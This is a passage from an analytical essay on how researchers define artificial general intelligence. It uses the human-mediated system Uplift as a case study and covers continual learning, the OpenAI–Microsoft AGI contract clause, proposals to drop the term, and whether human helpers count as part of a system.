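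A teacher speeds up learning that the system then keeps, while a helper supplies each answer. A person can do either with the same remark. Suppose a mediator tells Uplift that closing a town centre to cars would cut off some disabled residents. If Uplift is later asked about replacing paper bus tickets with a phone app and points out that some people can't use the app, it has learned from the remark. If it mentions disabled residents only when asked about closing a town centre, it has stored an answer. If a mediator has to repeat the point each time, Uplift hasn't stored the answer either.

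One way to tell whether people are teaching the system or answering for it is to count how many corrections it needs per 100 new questions. If the count falls from 60 in January to 10 in December, they have been teaching it, but if it stays at 60 all year, they have been answering for it, even if customers get equally good replies in both cases. The questions would have to stay equally hard and the mediators equally strict, since tired mediators could also make fewer corrections. This record would be much better evidence of learning than the size of Uplift's database.

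In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) kept a model's weights frozen and gave it an external memory that turned each episode of work into short written rules the model could look up later. One version learned from whether it had succeeded or failed, and another from people's corrections. Both initially performed as well as a version without the memory. They improved as their memories filled, while its performance stayed flat. This happened with both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5.

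They work for a company that focuses on AI memory, so they have an interest in the result. But they also tested the same software without the human contribution, a comparison that Kelley's 2019 study lacked. Corrections can evidently make a system better at its work. How far the improvement extends to new kinds of request matters more for AGI, because a stored rule may be little more than a stored answer when an old request is repeated.

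These definitions have quite different implications for Uplift. Legg and Hutter allow an agent to be anything, even a person pressing keys, so Uplift and its mediators could receive a score as a group, though the group may not be the right thing to score. If the agent is only the software, its mediators belong to the environment. An environment with several knowledgeable people would take an enormously long program to describe, so it would have almost no weight. Nearly all of Uplift's score would come from environments without mediators. Kelley conceded that the system stopped thinking when the humans left, so its universal intelligence would be very low.

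Uplift comes closer to meeting Wang's definition. It had a small budget, incomplete knowledge and no fixed list of topics, and it kept taking in new material. If this made its later answers better, it was adapting. Xu mentions the view that an AGI's developers shouldn't need to change its source code after release, and the mediators didn't change Uplift's code when they added ideas and emotional values. Uplift is weakest at working in real time, because its thoughts waited in a queue for people.

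Under Chollet's formula, the 10,000-fold efficiency advantage claimed by Uplift's builders could shrink a great deal or disappear, because the denominator includes the training of Uplift's language models as priors (P) and the mediators' contributions as experience (E). The builders would need to show that Uplift could handle problems well beyond anything its mediators had covered.

Uplift, as it normally ran, does not meet Bennett's standard, because an artificial scientist needs autonomy. It came closest in its final test, when it researched a country's policy problems without the team's intervention. That research is part of a scientist's work, but it involved reading about a subject rather than running experiments.

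Uplift's builders call it a "mediated artificial superintelligence", which is harder to defend than "a type of AGI". Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its general intelligence. They reject this definition, partly because it might be much harder to meet. Uplift is almost the exact opposite of such a system, since its builders saw people's contribution as its main attraction.

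### Whether a model that stops learning can be an AGI

Most language models don't change their weights once they are in use, and many researchers think this is a major reason why current models fall short of AGI. Even a clever new employee would soon lose the job if they forgot everything they learned at the end of each day.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey from August, presents the path to AGI as building systems that keep improving after release, as well as training stronger fixed models. Genewein and colleagues, whose report was last revised in November, go further, describing a "relatively broad consensus" that frozen models will not reach human-level AGI, even with retrieval and extra time to think. They list continual learning among the missing ingredients, along with much longer contexts and more reliable decisions in changing situations. "Consensus" may overstate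 the agreement, since OpenAI had announced two months earlier that AGI had probably begun.

They expect researchers to solve these problems by extending current methods, without a completely new kind of AI, and they expect some of these extensions to be necessary. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that current models are largely static because of catastrophic forgetting.

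The reply is that a system can learn without changing its weights, by writing notes to look up later and keeping a long record of its work in its context. People do this too. A lawyer who consults her files before a meeting still knows her client, even if some of that knowledge is in the files rather than in her head. The experiment by Tablan and colleagues supports this reply, since their models improved with frozen weights. Even Genewein and colleagues mention that some people use "continual learning" broadly enough to include saved notes and other reusable data.

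None of the definitions in this section requires a system to change its weights in order to learn. Xu requires a change in internal state and better performance, and a database inside the system could provide both. Chollet's formula depends on how much information the system used and how well it then copes with new situations, regardless of where it stores what it has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of databases, but they are testing for human-like memory, which is a different requirement from changing the weights.

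The dispute is mostly about whether notes work well enough. They clearly can for facts. If a client changes jobs, a one-line note is as good as any change to the model's weights. Skills are harder to convey in notes. Someone can read excellent notes on playing the violin and still be unable to play it, and an assistant that has to look up a hundred rules before each decision may be slow or may miss the rule that matters.

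The evidence so far is mixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as "increasing competence as the world changes" and compares updates to prompts, weights and model architecture under the same conditions. Methods that compress a long context made models more efficient and helped them manage memory, but did little to help them learn new tasks. This counts against the idea that compressing context better is enough by itself. It doesn't rule out using well-chosen written rules, which Tablan and colleagues found helpful.

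A fair test would probably have to last for months. It would give a frozen model with notes and a model that updates its weights the same unfamiliar job and the same teachers, then compare them on problems that neither had seen. If the model with notes kept up, it would be hard to deny that it had learned the job. If it stopped improving after a few weeks, the critics would have a strong case.

People may also be doing more of the learning than it seems. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval have "moved, not removed" the human, because someone still has to choose the prompt, the training settings and the material to look up. On this view, an ordinary chatbot is partly a mediated system, and its users do the adapting. This describes early chatbots better than agents that decide for themselves what to search for and write down.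 Kriuk also wants systems to change their own structure to suit the problem. That seems too much to require of an AGI, since people learn new jobs without changing the basic structure of their brains.

A system with full continual learning might still need human mediators. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* warns that a model that was safe at release could drift into unsafe behaviour as it learns, because malicious users feed it bad data or it loses some of its safety training. A company with such a model would have good reason to pay people to check what it learns, even if the model could learn well without them.

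## Why researchers define AGI differently, and the case for dropping the term

Uplift doesn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter but comes fairly close to meeting Wang's. The results differ because the definitions differ, and more information about Uplift wouldn't settle which definition to use.

Researchers define AGI differently because they use the term for different purposes and value different abilities. In at least one case, a lot of money also depended on the definition. Some researchers now think the field should drop the term.

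### Different purposes

An engineer tracking progress needs a scale that can measure today's systems, while a forecaster needs an event that can later be dated. Someone warning of danger cares about whichever ability would cause the harm, even if the system performs badly at everything else. Lawyers need a condition that two companies can check during a dispute.

One definition is unlikely to suit all of these people. Morris and colleagues wanted their "Levels of AGI" to help compare models, assess risks and measure progress. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, doubt that the same standard would be best for both assessing risks and measuring progress.

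Their example is the "Modern Turing Test" proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues rejected it because it might introduce alignment risks, meaning risks from an AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. That is a good reason not to run the test, but it doesn't suggest that a system which passed would lack general intelligence. Morris and colleagues therefore let a concern about safety influence what was supposed to be a measure of ability.

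### How forecasts change with the definition

The surveys of AI researchers show how much a definition can matter. Sarma and colleagues set the 2023 forecasts of when unaided machines could do every task, or every occupation, beside those from a year earlier (each date marks a 50% chance):

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

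A year of AI news moved the first date 13 years earlier, while asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it 69 years later. Even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

The survey's dates are outdated, since AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. By early 2026, central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fell in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. The gap in the survey may also exaggerate the effect of definitions, because some respondents probably reacted more to the wording than to a real difference in meaning.

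Toner offers a better reason to expect AI to meet different definitions of AGI at different times. Its abilities are "jagged", far ahead of people at some things and behind at others. If AI instead improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would meet most definitions at about the same time.

Suppose there are only five tasks, and AI reaches human level on them in 2030, 2030, 2031, 2031 and 2032. A definition of AGI that requires most of the tasks is met on the middle date, 2031, and one that requires all of them is met on the last, 2032. If the dates were instead 2022, 2025, 2028, 2036 and 2050, the two definitions would be met 22 years apart, in 2028 and 2050.

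A shared definition of AGI would show which disagreements are about the future, but it would not end them. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing, even when they agree on what they are forecasting.

### Different values

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe intelligence, like health, as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a child intelligent is describing what she can do and implying that those abilities are worth having. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having, and *Unsocial Intelligence* classifies these decisions.

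Anyone defining AGI has to decide whether to count only paid work. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, so it might include a nursery's care of a child but not a parent's.

Definitions also differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their framework. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this puzzling because Morris and colleagues value measurement, and physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones. They think putting mental work above physical work is a value judgement.

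Researchers disagree most clearly about how much different tasks matter for AGI. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were bad at arithmetic and at keeping to the facts, which implies that these matter less than strengths such as translation. Gary Marcus, who also knew about these weaknesses, considers arithmetic and logical reasoning necessary for AGI.

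Definitions also differ on whether intelligence includes choosing good goals. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. An AI told to make paperclips could fill the world with them and still be extremely intelligent by their measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could also include judging whether a goal is worth pursuing. A machine with that ability might refuse an instruction, which some people would want and others would find alarming.

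For a system that learns through people, the most important decision in defining AGI is whether intelligence belongs to individuals or to groups. Most AI tests measure a single model, while Bostrom also considers how firms, teams and whole countries can be intelligent. Uplift's builders valued collective thinking, so they naturally credited a group with the result. Holloway, who said the system was "made out of people", expected the machine to earn the credit alone.

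Blili-Hamelin and colleagues separate what counts as the system from where it is tested. A tester could count only the software and still test it in a busy office, where it has to ask staff for information and cope with their mistakes.

The taxonomy is good evidence that every definition involves choices, but weaker evidence that values cause the disagreement, because some of the choices have practical reasons. Morris and colleagues, for instance, leave out consciousness because nobody knows how to measure it in a machine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that a "useful" standard is always useful *to* someone, but that is also true of the metre, which few people dispute. Some disputes about AGI are also purely technical. For example, whether a change of programming language can reverse a ranking under Legg and Hutter's formula is a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on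 anyone's values.

### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People keep arguing about the proper use of these concepts, and the argument is part of using them. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts and still disagree about whether it is a real democracy, because each is defending a view of what democracy ought to be.

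Gallie set conditions to distinguish such concepts from ones that are merely confused. Among other things, the concept must credit something with an achievement, and the achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently. The people arguing must also all accept the authority of some original example.

AGI fits this description fairly well. Calling a system an AGI is usually praise, and people rank breadth, skill, learning and autonomy differently. Their shared example is the human being.

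Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, mention an account of privacy in which disagreement about what privacy means is desirable because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. Similarly, they want researchers to treat disagreement about AGI as a sign of conflicting values, instead of using a shared word that hides it.

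Still, many arguments about AGI don't go this deep. If one forecaster means "most jobs" and another means "every job", they may find, once they explain their definitions, that they expect exactly the same future. Gallie's idea applies only if they then argue about whose version is the real AGI, as some people do. Marcus, who helped write the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, later co-wrote a reply to Chen and colleagues, continuing the argument after both sides had explained their standards in print.

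An argument without end is harmless enough in philosophy, but it is a poor basis for a contract.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft depended partly on what AGI meant. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but the deal was meant to exclude AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Huxiu explains the exclusion as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission, because a technology meant to benefit all of humanity should not become one company's property.

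| Date | How the companies would recognise AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost the same definition as in OpenAI's charter | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023 | Systems able to make about $100 billion in profit, reportedly | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Revenue sharing, exclusive rights and access to research methods |
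| April 2026 | No test | Nothing in the published terms |

The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page agreement defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter. The definition gave no way to decide whether a particular system met it, so it is understandable that Huxiu's column complains that the contract never made clear what AGI was.

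The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* similarly complains that the milestone was neither concrete nor easy to observe. For a long time, the companies let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025).

The profit threshold was more concrete. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

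This profit threshold is a strange definition of intelligence. A company could earn that much from a single narrow product, and a brilliant system that its owner gave away would earn nothing. Uplift could have qualified with a thousand mediators answering every message, as long as customers paid enough. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term, because OpenAI had promised its investors a limited return, and this was roughly the point at which its technology could earn enough to pay them in full. Even so, the companies could have argued about whether a system was "able" to generate profits it had not yet made.

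OpenAI (2025) announced a new arrangement on 28 October under which it would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran until 2032 and included models made after AGI. But revenue sharing would last only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give them a definition of AGI to apply.

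A panel prevents one side from deciding alone, but its members would still have had to choose between "most" and "all" and decide how much human help to allow. If OpenAI earned $30 billion a year and owed Microsoft a tenth of it, each year the experts spent debating the definition would have meant another $3 billion owed to Microsoft.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later, they removed the AGI condition. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.

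The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and so did Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm. Huxiu reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed this in September, when he told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept, connected with the company's mission.

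Musk also had an interest in how AGI was defined, because his case against OpenAI was stronger if the company had already reached it. In his complaint, as published by HackerNoon, he argued that OpenAI had reached the threshold of AGI and therefore had to develop the technology for humanity instead of for profit. As evidence, he cited a remark by Microsoft's own scientists that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. This is weak support for his claim, since the scientists described that version as incomplete.

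Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, played the term down in 2025 while their companies' agreement relied on it. The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist later set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant when the time came, which makes the goal easier to meet.

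Commercial interest clearly affected who wanted AGI to arrive early or late, but it is a weaker explanation of what people say about AGI. While the clause was in force, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, yet it did not announce that AGI had probably begun until September 2026, when its payments no longer depended on such a declaration. The announcement may still have been good advertising. Huxiu also counted three different answers from three OpenAI leaders within about ten days. Altman said the company was not quite there, its chief research officer said it had come 80% of the way, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. They had much the same commercial interests, so something else must account for the difference.

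### The argument that people are not general either

Microsoft and OpenAI dropped AGI from their contract, and some researchers want everyone to stop using the term. The most radical argument is in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The paper argues that AGI is a flawed idea even in its most coherent form, because its standard example, the human being, is not general.

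Some people who call human intelligence general mean that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that such an adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Others mean that people can learn to specialise in anything. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, plays badly compared with programs that are not especially hard to write, and seems good only because other people are worse. People also can't navigate by echoes, as some animals do. They adapt very well, but mainly to the kinds of problem that mattered to their ancestors' survival.

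Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that this confuses *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. They argue that a human brain is general, as a computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and add that it would hardly matter if it were true, because people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems with the time and memory they have.

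Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the fraction, but it doesn't follow that people aren't general. In ordinary use, "general" means covering a wide range, and people do. A general store, likewise, doesn't have to sell everything. In Gallie's terms, Goldfeder and colleagues reject people as the shared example that keeps everyone arguing about the same concept, and few others seem ready to give that example up.

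They reply that a word matters when it names the goal of a whole field. If researchers believe that people are general, they may try to copy people and overlook useful things that people can't do. This is a fair criticism of a definition based on a list of human abilities. It is weaker against the charter, under which a machine could do the work in a completely inhuman way.

Goldfeder and colleagues also require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that each popular definition fails at least one requirement. They judge Chollet's inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". They fault the definition in OpenAI's charter twice, calling it impossible to assess where they attribute it to OpenAI and inconsistent where they attribute it to Morris and colleagues, who had only quoted it.

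Some researchers consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method is best on every problem. This criticism seems unfair, because the theorem treats all possible problems as equally important, while Legg and Hutter give far more weight to simple ones. Their formula also has no pass mark, so a limited agent just gets a lower score.

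Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the term AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which they define as intelligence that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks.

Focusing on learning is useful, but Chollet had already done so. The rest of the definition has the problems they find in others. Someone has to decide what is "important", just as someone has to decide what is economically valuable. A tester can time how fast a system learns one new task, but confirming that it can learn *anything* important would require the same ever-growing list of tasks that they criticize the charter for needing. SAI is also harder to achieve than most versions of AGI, since it has to beat people instead of matching them.

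They write that SAI points towards self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, and world models, which let it simulate events to plan. LeCun has promoted both for years, so SAI looks like another definition made to serve a purpose, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

A system with continual human mediation could in principle be an SAI, because the definition doesn't rule out human teachers. It would not need them for long, because it could learn to mediate better than they do. There is no sign that Uplift was close to doing this.

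### AGI as a goal for research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues, more modestly, that AGI shouldn't be the goal that guides the field. Its sixteen authors describe six traps that this goal makes worse. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing. The word "general" is an example, since the paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of a system's tasks, the variety of its data and the ability to cope with data it hasn't seen. Another trap is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for.

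The other traps are weak science, goals that only seem free of values, goals that researchers adopt because of luck or incentives, and the exclusion of people and disciplines that should have a say. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and varied goals, with more people involved in choosing them.

The recommendation to be specific is easy to support because people can check specific claims. In October 2025, as Huxiu recounts, an OpenAI vice-president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintained the list of problems pointed out that the model had only found existing solutions, and OpenAI deleted the post. Ten months later, the company announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems, and it published proofs that a computer could check. Mathematicians could not have checked a claim that the model was "closer to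 AGI" as they could these two claims.

Uplift's history also supports the recommendation. In their letter, its builders announced a "type" of AGI. If they had announced that their software and a stated number of mediators had reached the top score on a matrix reasoning test, readers would have immediately asked how the mediators scored without the software.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition would justify keeping AGI as a goal. They admit that careful work such as "Levels of AGI" avoids some of the traps, and that they can't rule out a version that avoids them all. But they think people expect so much of "intelligence" and "generality" that they will attach their hopes and fears to the term however carefully anyone defines it. They also object to the usual reason for making AGI a goal, which is to unite the field, because they think the field would benefit from pursuing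 many goals.

I find

 their criticism stronger than their alternative. If the field must have one overall goal, they want it to be supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better thing to want than AGI, but it is even vaguer, and people disagree about it at least as much. They have a good case against treating AGI as a scientific target, and a weaker one against using it as a rough name for what several companies are trying to build.

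### The fuzzy cloud and the drive to the Bay Area

Toner accepts that people can use vague words, such as "love" and "justice". She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud", a spread of related ideas that looks like a single point from far away. In the early 2000s, when AI systems sorted spam or read postcodes, every version of AGI was so remote that the differences hardly mattered. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so a listener can no longer tell from the word what the speaker means.

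Her evidence is that serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. In her example of three people discussing AGI, one means OpenAI's o3 model with some tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

Toner suggests naming the particular change that the speaker expects to matter:

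- AI that does all AI research and development, which could make progress accelerate sharply.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration for some other reason, which should change how people treat it.

These terms are much more informative than "AGI", and they separate cases that "AGI" lumps together. A mediated system is clearly not self-sufficient, but it might still be conscious. The terms are not perfectly precise, since people could argue about whether AI research is fully automated if a scientist still approves each project, which repeats the argument about human help. Toner accepts "superintelligence" as a general word for AI far beyond today's. It is also fuzzy, but it still describes something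 far off.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends vague talk of AGI by comparing it to a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area. Even a vague destination is enough to set a direction. A family leaving Chicago can head west for days before choosing between Oakland and San Jose, and it would be silly to cancel the trip because they haven't picked a street.

The Bay Area comparison is a good answer to the claim that a term is useless without an exact definition. A government can start preparing for AI that does most jobs without deciding whether "most" means 60% or 90%. The comparison also applies to Goldfeder and colleagues' objection, since a driver can reach the Bay Area even if its name describes it poorly.

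It is a weaker answer to Toner, who agrees that the word worked well when AGI was far off but disagrees about how far off it still is. From Chicago, San Francisco and San Jose are in nearly the same direction, but from a town halfway between them, one is north and the other is south. AI has reached a similar point, so people with different goals can't use "towards AGI" to decide what to do next. A company that wants to replace workers might add human reviewers to a system that already performs well, while a researcher who follows Chollet would want to know what the system can learn without them.

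Toner therefore has the better argument about contracts, forecasts and claims that a particular system is an AGI. Irving's comparison still works for people who only want to say that AI will become much more capable and deserves attention now. It doesn't help Uplift's builders, who said in 2019 that they had already reached AGI. Their readers needed to know which tasks the software could do and how many people were helping it.

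## Whether the human helpers are part of the system

Whether Uplift can be an AGI depends first on whether its mediators are part of it. Philosophers have argued for decades about the similar question of whether a person's notebook can be part of their mind.

### Otto and his notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that thinking doesn't have to happen inside the head. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to imagine a shape turned by 90 degrees but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen by pressing a button, and they often press it just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape as quickly, most people would call that part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently.

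In philosophy, the parity principle is the general rule that a job done outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he learns. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it. They argue that a man with an identical brain but with 51st Street written in his notebook would have a different belief.

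Clark and Chalmers don't think every handy object is part of a mind. They count Otto's notebook because he rarely acts without it when it would be relevant, can consult it easily, and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each fact when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this matters.

Other people can play the same role if there is enough trust, reliance and access. Clark and Chalmers suggest a secretary, an accountant or one partner in a very close couple. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife to recognise people for him.

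The parity principle provides the best philosophical argument for including Uplift's mediators in the system. Noticing a missing consideration and deciding how much it matters would count as thinking if the software did it, so by this principle it should also count when a person does it.

The mediators don't meet the conditions very well, though. Uplift consulted them routinely, but its thoughts had to wait in a queue. It could also reject their suggestions, whereas Otto doesn't weigh up what he reads in his notebook. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa quote a later version of the conditions, where Clark contrasts such trusted information with other people's opinions, which usually get more scrutiny.

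By these conditions, the mediators counted less as part of Uplift's mind the more carefully it judged their suggestions. Yet careful judgement would be the best sign of intelligence in the software. If Uplift accepted everything the mediators wrote, they would fit the conditions better, but the software would have done much less.

It is also unclear whose mind would be extended. Otto has a mind without his notebook. The mediators had minds without Uplift, but whether Uplift's software had one is part of the dispute. It would be at least as natural to say that the mediators' minds extended into Uplift as to say that Uplift's mind extended into them.

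### Superminds and packs

Thomas Malone, the founding director of a centre for collective intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believes that groups of people can be far smarter than any one person. In *Superminds*, he describes what people and computers could do by thinking together. He defines a supermind in Asian Management Insights (2023) as a group of individuals acting together "in ways that seem intelligent". His examples include companies, governments, the editors of Wikipedia and the global economy.

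Uplift and its mediators were clearly a supermind in this sense, but a labour market is also one. The definition supports calling the group intelligent, but it does not imply that the group is an AGI.

In Vernor Vinge's 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the "tines" are animals that are each about as clever as a wolf. Four or five of them can exchange thoughts through high-pitched sounds so quickly that they become a single person who can talk with a human. The tines find it confusing that humans call a single body a person.

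Engineers could build something similar from four programs, each stupid alone but together able to do whatever an educated adult can. It would be strange to deny that this system was an AGI just because it came in four pieces. Hendrycks and colleagues have testers switch off external tools so that the tools can't hide a missing ability. But a tester who switched off three of the four programs would destroy the intelligence the test was meant to measure.

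The pack analogy is therefore a good reason to count a system's database, its harness and any other models it uses as part of the system, but a weaker reason to count Uplift's mediators. A lone tine isn't a person, so the pack's intelligence must come from how its members combine. Each of Uplift's mediators was already a person and could have continued giving policy advice if the software had been shut down.

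### The case for leaving people out

Adams and Aizawa introduce their objection with a joke. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and the answer they attribute to Clark is that it was coupled to a mathematician.

The mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, is to conclude that a thing is part of a thinker because it is closely connected to the thinker. For example, the nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle.

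Adams and Aizawa say that a theory of what belongs to a mind needs a "mark of the cognitive", something that distinguishes mental processes from all others. They admit that psychology has no established one. They propose that a mental process must involve states whose meaning doesn't come from a convention. A thought about a tree has its meaning without anyone agreeing on it, unlike a stop sign, which means "stop" because people agreed that it would.

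Under their proposal, Uplift's mediators easily count as thinking, but its software might not, because people assigned the emotional values in its seed and the labels in its graph were words whose meanings people had settled long before. The mediators would then be the only part of the system that was definitely thinking. They would still not be part of Uplift's mind, since being connected to it isn't enough.

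Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the pencil joke works almost as well against the brain, since no single nerve cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4, yet nerve cells are parts of a mind. A part doesn't have to think by itself. But this shows only that the pencil *could* be part of a thinking system, and showing that it is requires more than a close connection.

*Cognitive Spread*, by Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, takes a middle position. It denies that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but holds that a connected system must also take responsibility, as a whole, for the meaning of what it does. Suppose Uplift told a town that closing its centre to cars would harm nobody, and a disabled resident objected. Someone or something would have to recognise the mistake and withdraw the advice. If only the mediators could do that, the responsibility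 would be theirs and not the whole system's.

A simpler reason to leave the mediators out is that a group that includes people isn't wholly artificial. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, summarises Malone's *Superminds* as giving machines the tasks that need specialised intelligence and people the tasks that need general intelligence. The general intelligence in such a group comes from the people, so the group isn't what most people mean by artificial general intelligence.

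Counting the human helpers as part of the system would also make it hard to exclude other groups of people who use software. If people plus software can be an AGI, an accountancy firm seems to be one, since its staff can do a wide variety of mental work and use computers all day.

Uplift's defenders could require the software to make a real difference to the result, but this wouldn't exclude the firm, because computers make an enormous difference to accountants' work. They could instead require the software to make the final choice, as Uplift's did. The firm could then qualify by letting a program choose among its employees' proposals, but that shouldn't be enough to make it an AGI.

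The case for excluding the human helpers is therefore stronger, at least for claims about AGI. Uplift's builders could fairly have said that they had made an intelligent group of people and software. To call the software an AGI, they would have to show that it was generally intelligent without live help from its mediators. What it had already learned from them can still count, just as a student can use what her teachers taught her in an exam.

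### Measuring people and machine separately

A tester doesn't have to settle the philosophy before measuring anything. The same people can take a test without the machine, the machine can take it without them, and then they can take it together. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

- People alone: 60
- Machine alone: 35
- Together: 80

Adding the machine to the people gained 80 − 60 = 20 questions. Adding the people to the machine gained 80 − 35 = 45. These gains add up to 65, not 80, because they leave out questions that either side could have answered alone.

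The 20 extra questions look like the machine's contribution, but the totals don't show how they came about. If the pair never misses a question that one side could answer alone, both of these records fit the same three totals:

| Who could answer the question alone | Pooling | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Only the people | 45 | 25 |
| Only the machine | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 15 | 35 |
| Neither, but they could together | 0 | 20 |
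| **Answered together** | **80** | **80** |

In the pooling column, the machine answered 20 questions that the people couldn't, so it deserves the credit for those. In the joint work column, the machine alone could answer only questions that the people could also answer alone, and the 20 extra questions needed both. The machine may have suggested a method, for example, and a person may have noticed an error in it. No measurement can determine what fraction of such an answer is due to the machine, just as none can determine how much of a child's height is due to food.

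The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, still offers a way to divide the credit. It averages what each side adds over every order in which they could join. The machine adds 35 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so it gets 27.5. The people get (60 + 45) / 2 = 52.5, and the two shares add up to 80. This would be a reasonable way to split a bonus, but it doesn't measure the machine's ability, since the machine alone still answers 35 questions.

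The software can't be credited with the score of 80 in either case. If a definition of AGI required a score of 75, the group would pass and the software would fall far short.

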